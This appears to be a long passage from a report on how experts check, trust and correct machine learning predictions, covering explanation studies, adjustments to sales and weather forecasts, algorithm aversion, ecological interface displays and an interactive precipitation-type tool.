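This kind of model shows what the computer calculates, but not which relation is true. The three kappa formulas are equally easy to read, and two of them are wrong. Removing an input and retraining the model may not help, because a model could partly infer asthma, for example, from wheezing and chronic lung disease, which are also in the pneumonia records. Editing the asthma term in the finished model avoids this because the other terms stay the same.

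### The argument that disagreement can mean discovery

The doctors knew independently that asthma is dangerous, and they could explain why the data suggested otherwise. An expert who has no such explanation will find it harder to decide whether the model is wrong. *Whether to trust* (Frame, Stothart and colleagues, 2024) points out that judging a model by experts' beliefs penalises it when it is more accurate than they are. One example is a breast-cancer screening model that outperformed six radiologists. If the radiologists had accepted only the results they expected, they would have rejected those on which the model was right and they were wrong.

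Suppose an expert and a model each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for 1,000 patients. The expert is right for 800 and the model for 850, and they disagree about 150. Exactly one of them is right in each disagreement, so the model is right in 100 and the expert in 50. The expert would be right for 800 patients by always overruling the model, 850 by always following it, and 900 if they could tell which disagreements were the model's errors.

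A model can outperform people by applying familiar relations more consistently, without identifying new ones. In the earlier lens-model example, the forecaster's accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.70 when the same imperfect weights were applied in the same way every evening. Frame and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the reasoning of a model that outperforms people should always conflict with what experts believe, because it has identified new relations. Better performance is weak evidence that any particular strange relation is a discovery.

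An expert who rejects every unfamiliar relation will miss any real ones the model has discovered, but an expert who defers to the model because of its overall accuracy may accept a serious error about a small group. For example, neural networks that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia were better on average than logistic regression, yet they had probably still learned, wrongly, that patients with asthma were at low risk.

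### Looking for a mechanism and testing it

Experts can begin by asking what could have produced the relation. In the asthma case, the proposed explanation was that patients with asthma received early and intensive treatment. A researcher could check this in hospital records. If the explanation is right, patients with asthma should have entered intensive care more often, and their advantage should shrink or disappear when they are compared with equally ill patients who received the same care.

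A plausible explanation for a learned relation still needs to be checked against other data. Caruana and colleagues found that their model's predicted risk of death jumped at ages 67 and 86. They suggested that retirement might explain the earlier jump, through changes in activity, insurance or willingness to seek care. The later jump might arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an accident of the data. They proposed training the model on another sample to see whether the jump at 86 remained. In his 2022 slides, Caruana treats jumps at round numbers as almost always the result of human behaviour or policy, which gives a doctor a reason to look for an administrative cause before a biological one.

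New data can expose a pattern that arose by chance. But new data from hospitals with the same habits would not have exposed the asthma problem, because patients with asthma would again have received intensive care and survived. To learn what happens without that care, researchers would have to withhold it, which would be unethical, as Caruana notes in his 2017 slides. At a mill, however, an engineer could add a small amount of chemical on half the shifts, chosen at random, and compare the kappa numbers. Operators would then no longer be choosing the dose according to the temperature, so a model that had learned only their habit would fail the test.

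How much evidence an expert should demand for a new relation depends on what it contradicts. Suppose a model would find the relation 80% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not. If the relation conflicts with a well-established effect, and the expert gives it a 1% chance of being real, the finding raises that chance to 14%. If it conflicts with a rule of thumb, and the expert gives it a 30% chance, the finding raises that to 87%. If it conflicts with a correctly applied conservation law, the starting chance is so close to zero that the expert should look for a fault in the data or the model.

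Experts can mistake a relation they routinely use for a law. A forecaster who applied the geostrophic formula in the tropics, where it is unreliable, would feel just as certain as one who checked a water budget. Before rejecting a model's relation as impossible, an expert should therefore be able to name the law it violates and the conditions under which that law holds.

Frame and colleagues propose a systematic way to compare a model with experts' knowledge. Developers first write that knowledge as a set of rules, which the experts test. The developers then run the rules and the machine learning model on the same data and display where the two agree. Experts investigate the disagreements and add to the rules anything that proves correct, which leaves fewer disagreements.

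The team tried this for three months with ten healthy adults who wanted to sleep better. Rules approved by sleep experts ranked each person's habits by how far they were from recommended practice. A model trained on that person's own data ranked the same habits by how strongly they helped to predict sleep. Most participants gave more weight to the experts' rules when they chose what to change. But the model's priorities for the changes they made were more closely related to the improvement in total sleep, with an r² of 0.76.

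This is encouraging but weak evidence that the model had learned something the rules lacked. Ten people is a small sample for such a correlation, participants chose their own changes, and there was no control group. A habit can also help to predict sleep without affecting it. For example, if someone drinks more coffee after a bad night and bad nights tend to follow one another, coffee could help to predict bad sleep without causing it.

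### Early studies of whether explanations help

Caruana's team found the asthma pattern by examining a whole model and discussing it with doctors. Most user studies test only whether a person makes better decisions when each prediction comes with an explanation or other information.

Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020), in *Misplaced Trust*, asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. Some questions came with a model's recommendation, and some of these also came with short videos about the model's design, training data, past performance and output for that question. Without a recommendation, participants were right 59% of the time about animals and 72% about crowds. Correct recommendations raised both figures to about 90%, and wrong ones lowered them to about 22% and 35%.

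Participants who watched any of the four kinds of video followed the recommendations more often, including wrong ones. But people could often choose whether to watch, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. When Suresh and colleagues compared the randomly assigned conditions, the only statistically significant increase was among participants who had to watch all the videos, who agreed with the model 8 percentage points more often about crowds. No kind of information made participants more accurate when the recommendation was wrong. The participants were ordinary adults judging photographs, so the study gives reason for caution about explanations in general but doesn't measure how experts respond to them.

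*Trust in Prediction Models* (Ooge and Verbert, 2021) studied four food and agriculture professionals with experience in predictive modelling. They examined forecasts of food prices without knowing how the model worked. Two trusted it and two did not, although their expertise was similar. Participants usually trusted the model less when its results were unexpected, and often trusted it more when they were expected. One trusted the forecast partly because it matched the expectation that prices usually rise. That match was weak evidence of the model's quality, because the expectation is so general. The model was a simple curve fitted to past prices and extended for five years, which Ooge and Verbert had chosen only for illustration. A study of four people cannot establish how often experts trust a model for this kind of reason.

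In *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of a model's forecasts with 14 control room operators from pulp production and mining. A dashboard displayed a forecast, the importance of each sensor to the model, and the sensors' recent values. The researchers covered a new forecast and asked the operators to predict it from the rest of the screen. Of the 13 operators whose strategies they report, only four used the explanations. The others looked at the sensors they normally rely on and worked out where the process was heading.

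The operators may still have been right to do so. They may have predicted the process well without predicting the model, and a good forecast would match their prediction either way. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend including forecasts that turn out to be wrong. All the operators in the mining group had trouble because the screen left out sensors they normally use. Some operators found the importance scores helpful for choosing which sensors to examine, so the scores could prompt a consistency check without replacing it.

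Reviews and field experience from this period are also discouraging. Smith and colleagues found that people doing cybersecurity work rarely used explanations after deployment, partly because they trusted their other tools more, and that the explanations they did use could lead them to accept errors. In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) concludes from a review of research that explanation techniques have seldom been effective for domain experts, who often find them too technical or irrelevant to the task.

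### Controlled studies from 2025 and 2026

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested feature attribution directly with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews. In each review, participants saw a model's risk score and decided whether there was a risk. Some cases had no explanation, and the others had a bar chart and short text based on one of eight versions of Shapley values. None of the versions improved accuracy, but explanations consistently made participants more confident, which gives an analyst less reason to look for contrary evidence.

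*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also reports that explanations raised confidence but left accuracy almost unchanged. Participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% with an added explanation. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), neutral explanations made people follow predictions more often without significantly changing their accuracy.

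Other results are more favourable. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with no measurable loss in people's ability to overrule wrong advice. The gain was small, at 2 to 4 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ran from no improvement to a 33% increase. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of the features in the individual image than with explanations based on typical examples. This suggests that the form of an explanation matters, but does not establish that either form is better than none. The same paper cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experienced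 clinicians did not benefit significantly.

Greater persuasion alone can also raise accuracy. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a language model. Some of the model's answers had a supporting citation. The table shows what the physicians did when their own answer differed from the model's.

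| Advice | Physician was wrong and adopted correct advice | Physician was right and resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

Suppose there are 100 disagreements and the model is right in 80. At these rates, the physicians would reach the right answer in about 69 cases if the advice had citations and in 46 if it did not. If the model were right in only 40, they would reach the right answer in about 52 cases with citations and 69 without. Citations would therefore improve the physicians' answers with a good model and worsen them with a poor one, assuming that the citations caused the difference.

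The physicians also became worse at separating correct advice from wrong advice when it came with a citation. Without a citation, they adopted 34% of correct advice and 8% of wrong advice, a gap of 26 percentage points. With a citation, they adopted 77% and 65%, a gap of 12 points. A citation is a different kind of explanation from a response curve, but an engineer evaluating either should measure this gap as well as overall accuracy.

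Ratings of how useful people find an explanation cannot show whether a model has learned the wrong direction for an effect. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave a chart of the most important inputs an average of 4.5 out of 5. One praised it for clearly highlighting the main risk factors. A chart that ranked asthma as important without showing whether it raised or lowered the risk could earn the same praise even if the model had the direction wrong.

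The poor results for individual predictions are consistent with the pneumonia case. An attribution explains a prediction by giving each variable a share of it, and a fraud analyst may not independently know how large each share should be. The doctors only had to judge the direction of one effect, they knew what it should be, and they had time to discuss it. Smith and colleagues likewise found that explanations were more useful to people who develop and maintain models, and who check them for obvious biases, than to people who use the predictions. This favours having experts inspect a model's relations before it is deployed over attaching an attribution to every prediction.

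Support for such inspections still comes more from examples than from experiments. Researchers could test the inspections by taking several models, reversing one well-known effect in half of them, and counting how many reversals experts find and how many correct relations they reject.

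## Whether expert corrections make forecasts more accurate

An expert who doubts a model's prediction often cannot change the model but can adjust its prediction before passing it on. A weather forecaster may lower the predicted maximum temperature by two degrees, and a sales planner may raise next month's forecast because of a promotion. Anyone who records both numbers can later compare them with the outcome to see whether the correction made the forecast more accurate.

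### Scoring a correction

Let e be the amount by which the outcome exceeds the model's forecast, and c the amount that the expert adds. The corrected forecast is then off by e − c. A correction in the right direction reduces the error if it is less than twice the size of e.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives the example of a planner who raises a sales forecast from 600 units to 650. Sales turn out to be 580, so the error grows from 20 units to 70. If sales had been 620, the planner would have been right to raise the forecast, but the error would still have grown, from 20 units to 30.

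Corrections can help on average even if most of them do harm. Suppose a forecaster changes the guidance's maximum temperature on four days:

| Day | Guidance | Corrected forecast | Outcome | Error of guidance | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 18 °C | 19 °C | 17 °C | 1 °C | 2 °C |
| Tuesday | 22 °C | 21 °C | 23 °C | 1 °C | 2 °C |
| Wednesday | 15 °C | 16 °C | 15 °C | 0 °C | 1 °C |
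| Thursday | 20 °C | 12 °C | 11 °C | 9 °C | 1 °C |

Three of the four corrections made the forecast worse, but Thursday's improved it enough to cut the average error from 2.75 °C to 1.5 °C. The forecaster had seen that thick fog would last all day on Thursday and keep the sun from warming the ground. Changing only Thursday's forecast would have cut the average error to 0.75 °C. Scoring corrections separately by size and by direction (upward or downward) therefore helps show which kinds improve the forecast.

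A study can also compare expert corrections with a simple average of the expert's forecast and the model's. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) cites evidence that such combinations are more accurate than either forecast alone. In the example, averaging the guidance with the corrected forecast gives an average error of about 2.1 °C, which is better than the guidance but worse than the full corrections. Because the corrected forecast already includes the guidance, averaging the two only halves each correction. For a fair test, the expert has to write down an independent estimate before seeing the guidance.

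The choice of days can also distort the result. *Weather forecasts become more important for reducing mortality as the climate warms* (Shrader, Thies and colleagues, 2026) found that US forecasts had on average been too cool for days that turned out very hot. When the researchers grouped days by forecast temperature instead, the average error was zero, so the forecasts were not biased. They looked too cool because the hottest days tend to be those that exceeded their forecasts.

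Suppose the guidance predicts a high of 33 °C on many days, and half of them reach 36 °C while the other half reach 30 °C. A forecaster who always adds 2 °C reduces the error on the hotter days from 3 °C to 1 °C but increases it on the cooler days from 3 °C to 5 °C. Evaluators who scored only the hotter days would mistake this habit for skill. They can avoid this mistake by selecting days based on something known before the temperature is observed, such as the guidance or the size of the correction.

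### Corrections to company sales forecasts

Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies in Britain: a drug maker, a food company, a maker of cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software forecast the sales of every product, and planners could then change the forecast. In a working paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) report that the three manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer changed 8% in one group of products and 14% in another.

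At the manufacturers, the experts' changes to the forecasts reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large changes helped more than small ones, which made little difference and sometimes made forecasts worse. Downward changes helped much more than upward ones, and more than a third of the upward changes were in the wrong direction. Avoiding half of these wrong-direction changes would have lowered the error by 7 percentage points.

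Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners make a large change only when they have good information, because a big mistake would attract their managers' attention. They attribute the poor results of upward changes mainly to optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing may encourage. They found no evidence that planners had expected promotions to take effect too soon.

Part of the difference may come from measuring error as a percentage of actual sales. If a company sells 100 units, a forecast of 300 has an error of 200%, while a forecast that is too low can never have an error above 100%. Percentage errors therefore penalise excessive upward changes more heavily. But this cannot explain why so many upward changes were in the wrong direction, so optimism is still a good explanation.

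If the manufacturers had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. Fildes and Goodwin do not recommend this ban for most companies, because planners could then not allow for a promotion the software had left out.

The retailer's upward changes raised the average percentage error from 32% to 65%, but its planners were often not trying to predict the most likely sales. They wanted enough stock to avoid running out, so they might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 to cover all but the most extreme demand. It was therefore unfair to score 550 as a prediction of sales. The retailer was still wrong to call these numbers forecasts, and it had never worked out what risk of running out was acceptable. Evaluators could similarly misjudge a weather forecaster who raised a wind forecast because missing a gale is worse than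 a false alarm.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) re-analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while large downward changes were especially helpful. Correcting the adjusted forecasts for bias improved them further, which suggests that some of the planners' errors were predictable.

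Forecasts improved for only about half of the products, but the changes could have been worthwhile because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses, as they did on the four days above. However, planners spent much of their time on changes that did not help. The pharmaceutical company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of its managers' time.

### Known relations and hunches

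Whether a correction helps depends on how closely it follows the model's error. The squared error after a correction is

(e − c)² = e² − 2ec + c²

If a forecaster's changes are unrelated to the errors in the guidance, and the guidance is right on average, the middle term averages zero. The changes then increase the average squared error by the average of c². Suppose the guidance has a root-mean-square error of 2 °C. Changes of 1 °C in either direction would raise it to √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24 °C, while changes of 0.2 °C would raise it only to about 2.01 °C. Small changes of this kind therefore add little error, which is consistent with what happened at the manufacturers.

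A correction is more likely to reduce the model's error if it uses a relation that the model leaves out. The software in the four companies used simple methods that project past sales forward. A planner who knows that prices will be cut next month, and that price cuts raise sales, has useful information that the software lacks. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) describes a 2013 study in which planners' changes improved forecasts for promotions, particularly when the statistical model did not account for promotions. Planners would probably have less to add to a machine learning model that took the promotion calendar as an input.

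A planner who knows that a price cut raises sales may still not know by how much. If a forecast leaves out a price cut that adds 20% to sales, and the planner raises the forecast by 50%, the corrected forecast is worse than the original, even though the planner was right that sales would rise.

Laboratory experiments reviewed in the 2006 working paper support the distinction. Participants' changes tended to improve accuracy when they had reliable information about an event missing from the model and random variation did not hide the event's effect. But participants often changed forecasts without any such information, partly because they saw patterns in random variation. In an experiment by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept making such changes even though a display showed that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

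An expert's hunch can sound like knowledge of how variables are related. Fildes and Goodwin give the example of a planner who attributes a jump in sales to customers stocking up before a price increase. Sales did not jump before the previous year's increase, which the planner attributes to high interest rates and great uncertainty. Customers may well behave this way, but an explanation that fits both a jump and its absence does not help to predict next month's sales.

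The field studies cannot reliably separate well-founded corrections from hunches. In a survey of 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for their changes, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. The 2025 re-analysis found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed to react to irrelevant or less informative cues instead. However, without a record of what a planner knew, researchers can easily mistake a lucky hunch for a well-founded correction, or a well-founded correction that went wrong for a hunch.

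A weather service could collect better evidence by asking forecasters to give a reason for each correction before the outcome is known. They might record that the guidance was inconsistent with the dew point, that satellite images showed unexpected cloud, or that they had no specific reason. Suppose 60% of corrections based on a known relation improved the forecast, compared with 50% of those made without a specific reason. The service would need nearly 400 corrections of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

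*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model make the corrections, but allows only certain kinds of change and requires evidence for each. This would record the reasons for the corrections, though someone would still have to check whether those reasons were good.

### Too little weight on a model, or too much

People sometimes abandon a model after seeing it make a mistake they would forgive in a person, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. People can also discount a model before it has made any mistakes. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which forecasters gave less weight to the same advice when it was labelled as a statistical prediction.

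Abeliuk and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to machine forecasts during an eight-month forecasting tournament. The questions concerned political and economic events, such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won on a particular date. All the participants could see charts of past data, but only one group also saw a machine forecast. The researchers assumed that a person in this group combined the two sources as

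y = αx + (1 − α)m

where y is the person's final forecast, x is what the person believed beforehand, m is the machine forecast, and α is the weight on the person's own belief. They could not observe x directly, so they estimated it from the group that saw no machine forecast.

The average α was 0.86, so someone who believed an event had a 40% chance and then saw a machine forecast of 70% would move only to about 44%. More skilled forecasters put somewhat more weight on the machine and were better at recognising when it would be helpful. Participants trusted the machine less after it had performed poorly. They trusted it more when it agreed with what they already believed, especially if they were less skilled. Together, all the factors the researchers examined explained less than a fifth of the variation in α.

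A weight of 0.86 may seem like aversion, but it can be reasonable. If H is the person's typical error, M is the machine's, and r is the correlation between their errors, the weight that minimises the squared error is

α = (M² − rMH) / (M² + H² − 2rMH)

Suppose the machine's typical error is 20% larger than the person's. If their errors are independent, the best α, the weight on the person's forecast, is 0.59. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both forecasts rely on the same past data, the best α is 0.92. Averaging in the machine's forecast then improves accuracy very little, since it is slightly worse and its errors are mostly the same as the person's.

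Abeliuk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by using their fitted weights to simulate what would happen if people trusted the machines more. People and machines had performed about equally well overall. In the simulation, more trust improved forecasts on questions where the machine was good but worsened them where it was poor. Recognising which machine forecasts were good would have helped more than trusting them all. The researchers could not distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own belief, because both produce a high α.

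People are more likely to over-rely on an aid when checking it takes effort and when they have not seen it fail, as with the students in the simulated spacecraft plant. Seeing a model fail can therefore protect users from over-reliance, but it can also cause algorithm aversion, depending on whether they respond by checking its outputs more carefully or by disregarding them.

At the mill, for example, a dirty probe may cause the model to miss the true kappa number by five units. An operator who accepts the next forecast without checking the probe relies too much on the model. If the operator cleans and tests the probe but then ignores the model for months, the mill loses a useful forecast because of a fault that has been fixed.

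### The case for human weather forecasters

The Met Office is testing Google's latest AI weather model, WeatherNext 3, but its 2026 article *Exploring future forecasting* still calls expert meteorologists "indispensable" because they interpret subtle signals in the atmosphere, resolve disagreements between models, and provide clear advice and warnings. Steve Ramsdale, a Met Office fellow in operational meteorology, also defends human expertise in *Beyond the forecast* (2026).

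The Met Office's *What do meteorologists do?* explains that part of this work is checking whether model output is consistent with current observations. If forecasters find unexpected cloud, for instance, they consider how it will affect the forecasts for that day and the following days.

*The changing role of operational meteorology towards a transdisciplinary approach* (Davies, Fowler and colleagues, 2025) argues that a forecast's value also depends on how people are warned. In October 1987, the Met Office missed a storm that badly damaged southern England. Satellite images showed it developing, but forecasters were still learning what such images meant for a storm's speed and strength. Even a perfect forecast would have had limited value, because there was no system for warning people to act. In the summer of 2007, the Met Office forecast the heavy rain, but it had no effective working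 relationship with the Environment Agency, which issued the flood warnings. Comparing corrected with uncorrected temperatures would not measure the value of such advice and coordination.

### Does intervention still help on routine days?

Davies and colleagues also give some of the best arguments for forecasters intervening less. A four-day forecast is now as accurate as a one-day forecast was 30 years ago, and they consider forecasts for days two to five good enough for most purposes. They leave open whether future AI tools could take over the forecaster's decisions or people would still be needed for quality control and advice.

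As guidance improves, a forecaster has less error to remove. Suppose a forecaster's own estimate has a typical error of 2 °C, independent of the errors in the guidance. If the guidance also has a typical error of 2 °C, the best combination of the two has an error of 1.41 °C, which is 0.59 °C less than the guidance alone. If the error of the guidance falls by a third, to 1.33 °C, the best combination has an error of 1.11 °C, and the gain is only 0.22 °C. In practice the gain would be smaller, because forecasters base much of their own estimate on the same models and observations as the guidance.

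Shrader and colleagues found that errors in US day-ahead temperature forecasts fell by 34% between 2005 and 2023, but this figure does not show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from forecasters. They also surveyed 48 professional forecasters about how they would spend money to improve forecasts. The forecasters ranked improvements to models, data and computing above staffing as ways to increase accuracy, but ranked hiring more highly skilled meteorologists second as a way to help the public. Many warned that AI models without human involvement could make forecasts worse. Forecasters have an interest in saying so, though they went against that interest when they ranked models above staffing for accuracy.

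Corrections that matter most can have little effect on average accuracy. Shrader and colleagues found that forecast errors had no significant effect on deaths on days with moderate temperatures, but that forecasts that were too cool were especially deadly on hot days. Suppose a forecaster reduces the forecast error by 2 °C on ten dangerously hot days and leaves the guidance unchanged on all other days. The average error for the year falls by only about 0.05 °C, but those corrections might save lives.

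Leaving routine forecasts alone is therefore compatible with keeping forecasters. A small change is unlikely to help anyone on a mild day with accurate guidance, but a forecaster has a specific reason to intervene, and more to gain, when observations conflict with the guidance and an error would be dangerous. The Met Office, in its own account of AI and its staff, says operational meteorologists use their expert knowledge "where it counts".

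That policy depends on forecasters being able to pick the right days, and the Met Office article includes no scores showing that they can. A weather service could find out by storing the original guidance with every forecast it issues, including those that forecasters left unchanged. It could then count how often forecasters corrected a serious error, missed one, or made a good forecast worse.

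## Displays and tools that support the check

Forecasters and operators can correct a wrong prediction only if they notice it, which depends partly on what they can compare on their screens. Designers have tried to make the comparison easier by placing related variables side by side, drawing the balances between them, letting experts change a model's inputs, and having software compute the check.

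### Related variables on one screen

Putting the relevant readings next to a prediction mainly saves time. In the earlier example of ordinary plant faults, checking 1,000 diagnoses saved 210 minutes but took 349 in total, even at 15 seconds per check. If a better screen cut each check to five seconds, the total time spent would fall to about 182 minutes, and checking every diagnosis would be worthwhile, assuming the quicker check still revealed 70% of the wrong diagnoses.

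The pulp mill operators whom Zhang and colleagues observed already plot related variables in one graph. If data from the last few hours don't explain a deviation, they look back weeks, months or even a year for a similar episode to see what worked then. The team's prototype dashboard therefore included a panel for plotting current and past sensor readings together. Nearly all the five operators who tested the dashboard in February 2024 used this panel extensively.

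Variables with different units are hard to read on one chart. A 2 °C drop looks flat next to a flow that varies by hundreds of litres. Designers could divide each variable by its usual variation. If the temperature normally varies by 0.5 °C, the drop becomes four units and stands out. But rescaled values no longer add up, so an operator could not use them to check a water budget.

Forecasters can make a similar comparison by laying a radar image under a map of predicted storm types. Suppose the map has a supercell over a town at 6 p.m., but the radar shows the only storm then is 40 km further east. This mismatch counts against the physics-based simulation that placed the storm there, but the storm-type network's label could still be right. To check the label, the forecaster would look in the radar's wind measurements for air moving towards the radar right beside air moving away, a sign of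 rotation. Forecasters who tried an interactive display of this network came to trust it more, but the study didn't test whether they became better at spotting its errors.

How closely a screen should combine related values depends on the task. In an experiment on power plant displays that Catherine Burns published in 2000, people detected faults fastest when the display combined the values only slightly, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately with the most integrated display. A simple indicator may therefore be enough for an expert to notice an odd forecast, but working out which value is wrong requires seeing how the values fit together.

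### Ecological interface design

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen, who studied how people control complex plants, introduced ecological interface design in 1992. It is meant to make the laws and limits that govern a plant directly visible, so that operators do not have to work them out from separate readings.

Designers start with an abstraction hierarchy, a description of the plant at five levels. The table shows the hierarchy for DURESS, a simulated plant that Vicente and others used in experiments. DURESS has two reservoirs, and the operator sets pumps, valves and heaters so that each reservoir delivers water at the required rate and temperature.

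| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Delivering enough water at the right temperature |
| Abstract function | The laws it obeys | Balances of water and energy |
| Generalised function | Its processes | Pumping, storing and heating |
| Physical function | Its components and their settings | Valve openings, heater power |
| Physical form | Their location and appearance | Where each pipe and valve is |

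Operators can go down a level to see how the plant achieves something, or up a level to see why it needs to. If the water is too cold, for example, the operator can look at the energy balance, find that too little heat is entering, and trace this to a heater setting. Conventional displays mostly show the components and the goals, so operators have to work out the balances themselves.

The ecological display for DURESS shows each balance graphically. For water, a bar at the top represents the inflow, a bar at the bottom represents the outflow, and a line joins their ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal. If 6 litres a second enter and 5 leave, the line slants, and the water level drawn beside it should rise as the volume grows by 60 litres a minute. If the level stays steady, water is leaking or a sensor is wrong.

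The display treats energy in the same way. In steady running, the heater power Q and the water temperature T satisfy

Q = c F (T − T₀)

where F is the flow in litres a second, T₀ is the temperature of the incoming water, and c is about 4.19 kJ per litre per °C. Heating 5 litres a second from 10 °C to 40 °C takes about 630 kW. If the heater reading is 630 kW but the water stays at 34 °C, only about 500 kW is leaving with the water. The missing 130 kW would appear as a difference in length between two bars.

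In the longest DURESS experiment, by Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente, six people ran the plant almost daily for six months. Three used a display that showed the components and goals, and the other three used one that also showed the balances. In normal operation the two groups took about the same time on average, but people who couldn't see the balances occasionally took about twice as long as usual. Those who could see them were better at detecting and diagnosing faults.

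With three people in each group, one unusually able participant could account for much of the difference. In a 1998 analysis, the researchers also found that people benefited from the ecological display only if they thought about what it showed. Someone who learned to react to its shapes without considering the physics could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly. Such a person resembles the students who opened every necessary reading in the simulated spacecraft plant but did not take in the values.

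Other simulations give some support. In 2001, Ham and Yoon compared three displays of a nuclear plant's cooling system, and people performed significantly better with the display that explicitly linked processes to the balances they serve.

A balance shown on a display can reveal a faulty value only if each value in it is measured independently. Suppose a plant has no outflow meter, and the software computes outflow as inflow minus the change in storage. If the inflow sensor reads 1 litre a second too high, the computed outflow is also too high, and the balance still closes. In 2004, Reising and Sanderson studied this problem by giving people displays with either the minimum number of sensors or a full set. People diagnosed failures best when they had an ecological display and the full set of sensors.

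A designer could draw a machine learning forecast's flows and levels as a balance, so that an inconsistent forecast would appear as a line that leans the wrong way. But the same problem would arise if the software derived the predicted outflow from the other predictions, because the display would then always look consistent. The DURESS experiments did not include machine learning forecasts, so they support this use only indirectly.

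Air traffic researchers have tested ecological displays that use more than one source of data. Their display draws a triangle covering the speeds and headings that would bring one aircraft too close to another. The aircraft's symbol comes from radar, while the triangle comes from the position the aircraft broadcasts. If the broadcast position is wrong, the triangle no longer points to the symbol. The mismatch is easy to see with two aircraft but difficult to see with many overlapping triangles. *Ecological Interface Design* (2016) reports that an added feature of the display helped people detect sensor failures, especially in complex scenarios. A display can make the link between triangle and aircraft explicit by highlighting the matching aircraft when the controller clicks on a triangle.

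### Changing a winter weather profile

Changing a model's inputs can reveal relations that a single forecast does not show. *Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification* (Becker, Gagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool for changing the inputs to a neural network that estimates the probabilities of rain, snow, freezing rain and ice pellets.

Precipitation type depends on the temperatures that the precipitation falls through. Snow that falls through a warm layer melts. If it then falls through a deep layer of freezing air, it refreezes into ice pellets, but if that layer is shallow, it can stay liquid and freeze on the ground as freezing rain. The network's 84 inputs are the temperature, dew point and two wind components at 21 heights up to 5 km.

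A forecaster clicks on a map and sees this profile, with the four probabilities below it. Dragging a point on the profile immediately updates the probabilities. Suppose the forecast has a warm layer aloft and a ground temperature of −0.5 °C, and the network gives 60% for freezing rain and 20% for rain. A nearby thermometer reads 0.5 °C, so the forecaster drags the ground temperature up by 1 °C, expecting the warmer air to favour rain. If freezing rain falls to 35% and rain rises to 50%, the network has responded in the right direction. The change also shows the forecaster that today's forecast depends heavily on one uncertain temperature. If freezing rain had risen to 75% instead, the forecaster would have reason to doubt the network or the edited profile.

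This kind of test is useful because small temperature errors can change the forecast. Becker and colleagues cite evidence that estimates of near-surface temperature can be wrong by 4 °C or more, while a change of less than half a degree can alter the precipitation type. In a storm at Christmas 2023, the HRRR, a physics-based model, switched from freezing rain to rain exactly where the surface temperature reached 0 °C. The network gave both types low probabilities from about −1 to 0.5 °C, which better reflects the uncertainty.

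### When an edit creates an impossible state

Changing one input alone can produce a combination of values that real air could not have. Suppose the air at the ground is 1 °C with a dew point of 0.5 °C, and the forecaster drags the temperature down to −1 °C to see whether rain would turn to freezing rain. If the dew point stays at 0.5 °C, the edited air has a relative humidity of about 112%. The network still returns four probabilities that add up to 100%, but the forecaster can learn little about real weather from them.

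Raising the temperature at only one height can also create an unrealistic profile. If the air is −1 °C both at the ground and 250 m up, raising only the ground value to 3 °C makes the temperature fall with height by 16 °C per kilometre. Unsaturated air overturns when the temperature falls faster than about 9.8 °C per kilometre, so this layer would quickly mix. A more realistic test would change the temperature throughout the layer near the ground and adjust the dew point with it.

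The network has an uncertainty score that might warn of strange inputs. It produces an amount of evidence eₖ for each of the four types, and the score is

u = 4 / Σ (eₖ + 1)

The score u is 0.1 when the evidence totals 36 and 0.8 when it totals only 1. The higher score suggests that the training data contained few similar profiles. Becker and colleagues expect the interactive tool to help people find inputs outside the training data. However, they found that the score added nothing to the probabilities for individual forecasts when the choice was between freezing rain and ice pellets. A low score therefore does not show that an edited profile is possible or that the prediction is right.

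The full set of probabilities is more useful than the most likely type alone. When freezing rain was observed, the network ranked ice pellets first in 24% of cases and rain first in 16%. In 77% of the cases where it ranked ice pellets first, it ranked freezing rain second. A display showing only the top-ranked type would have hidden the risk of freezing rain.

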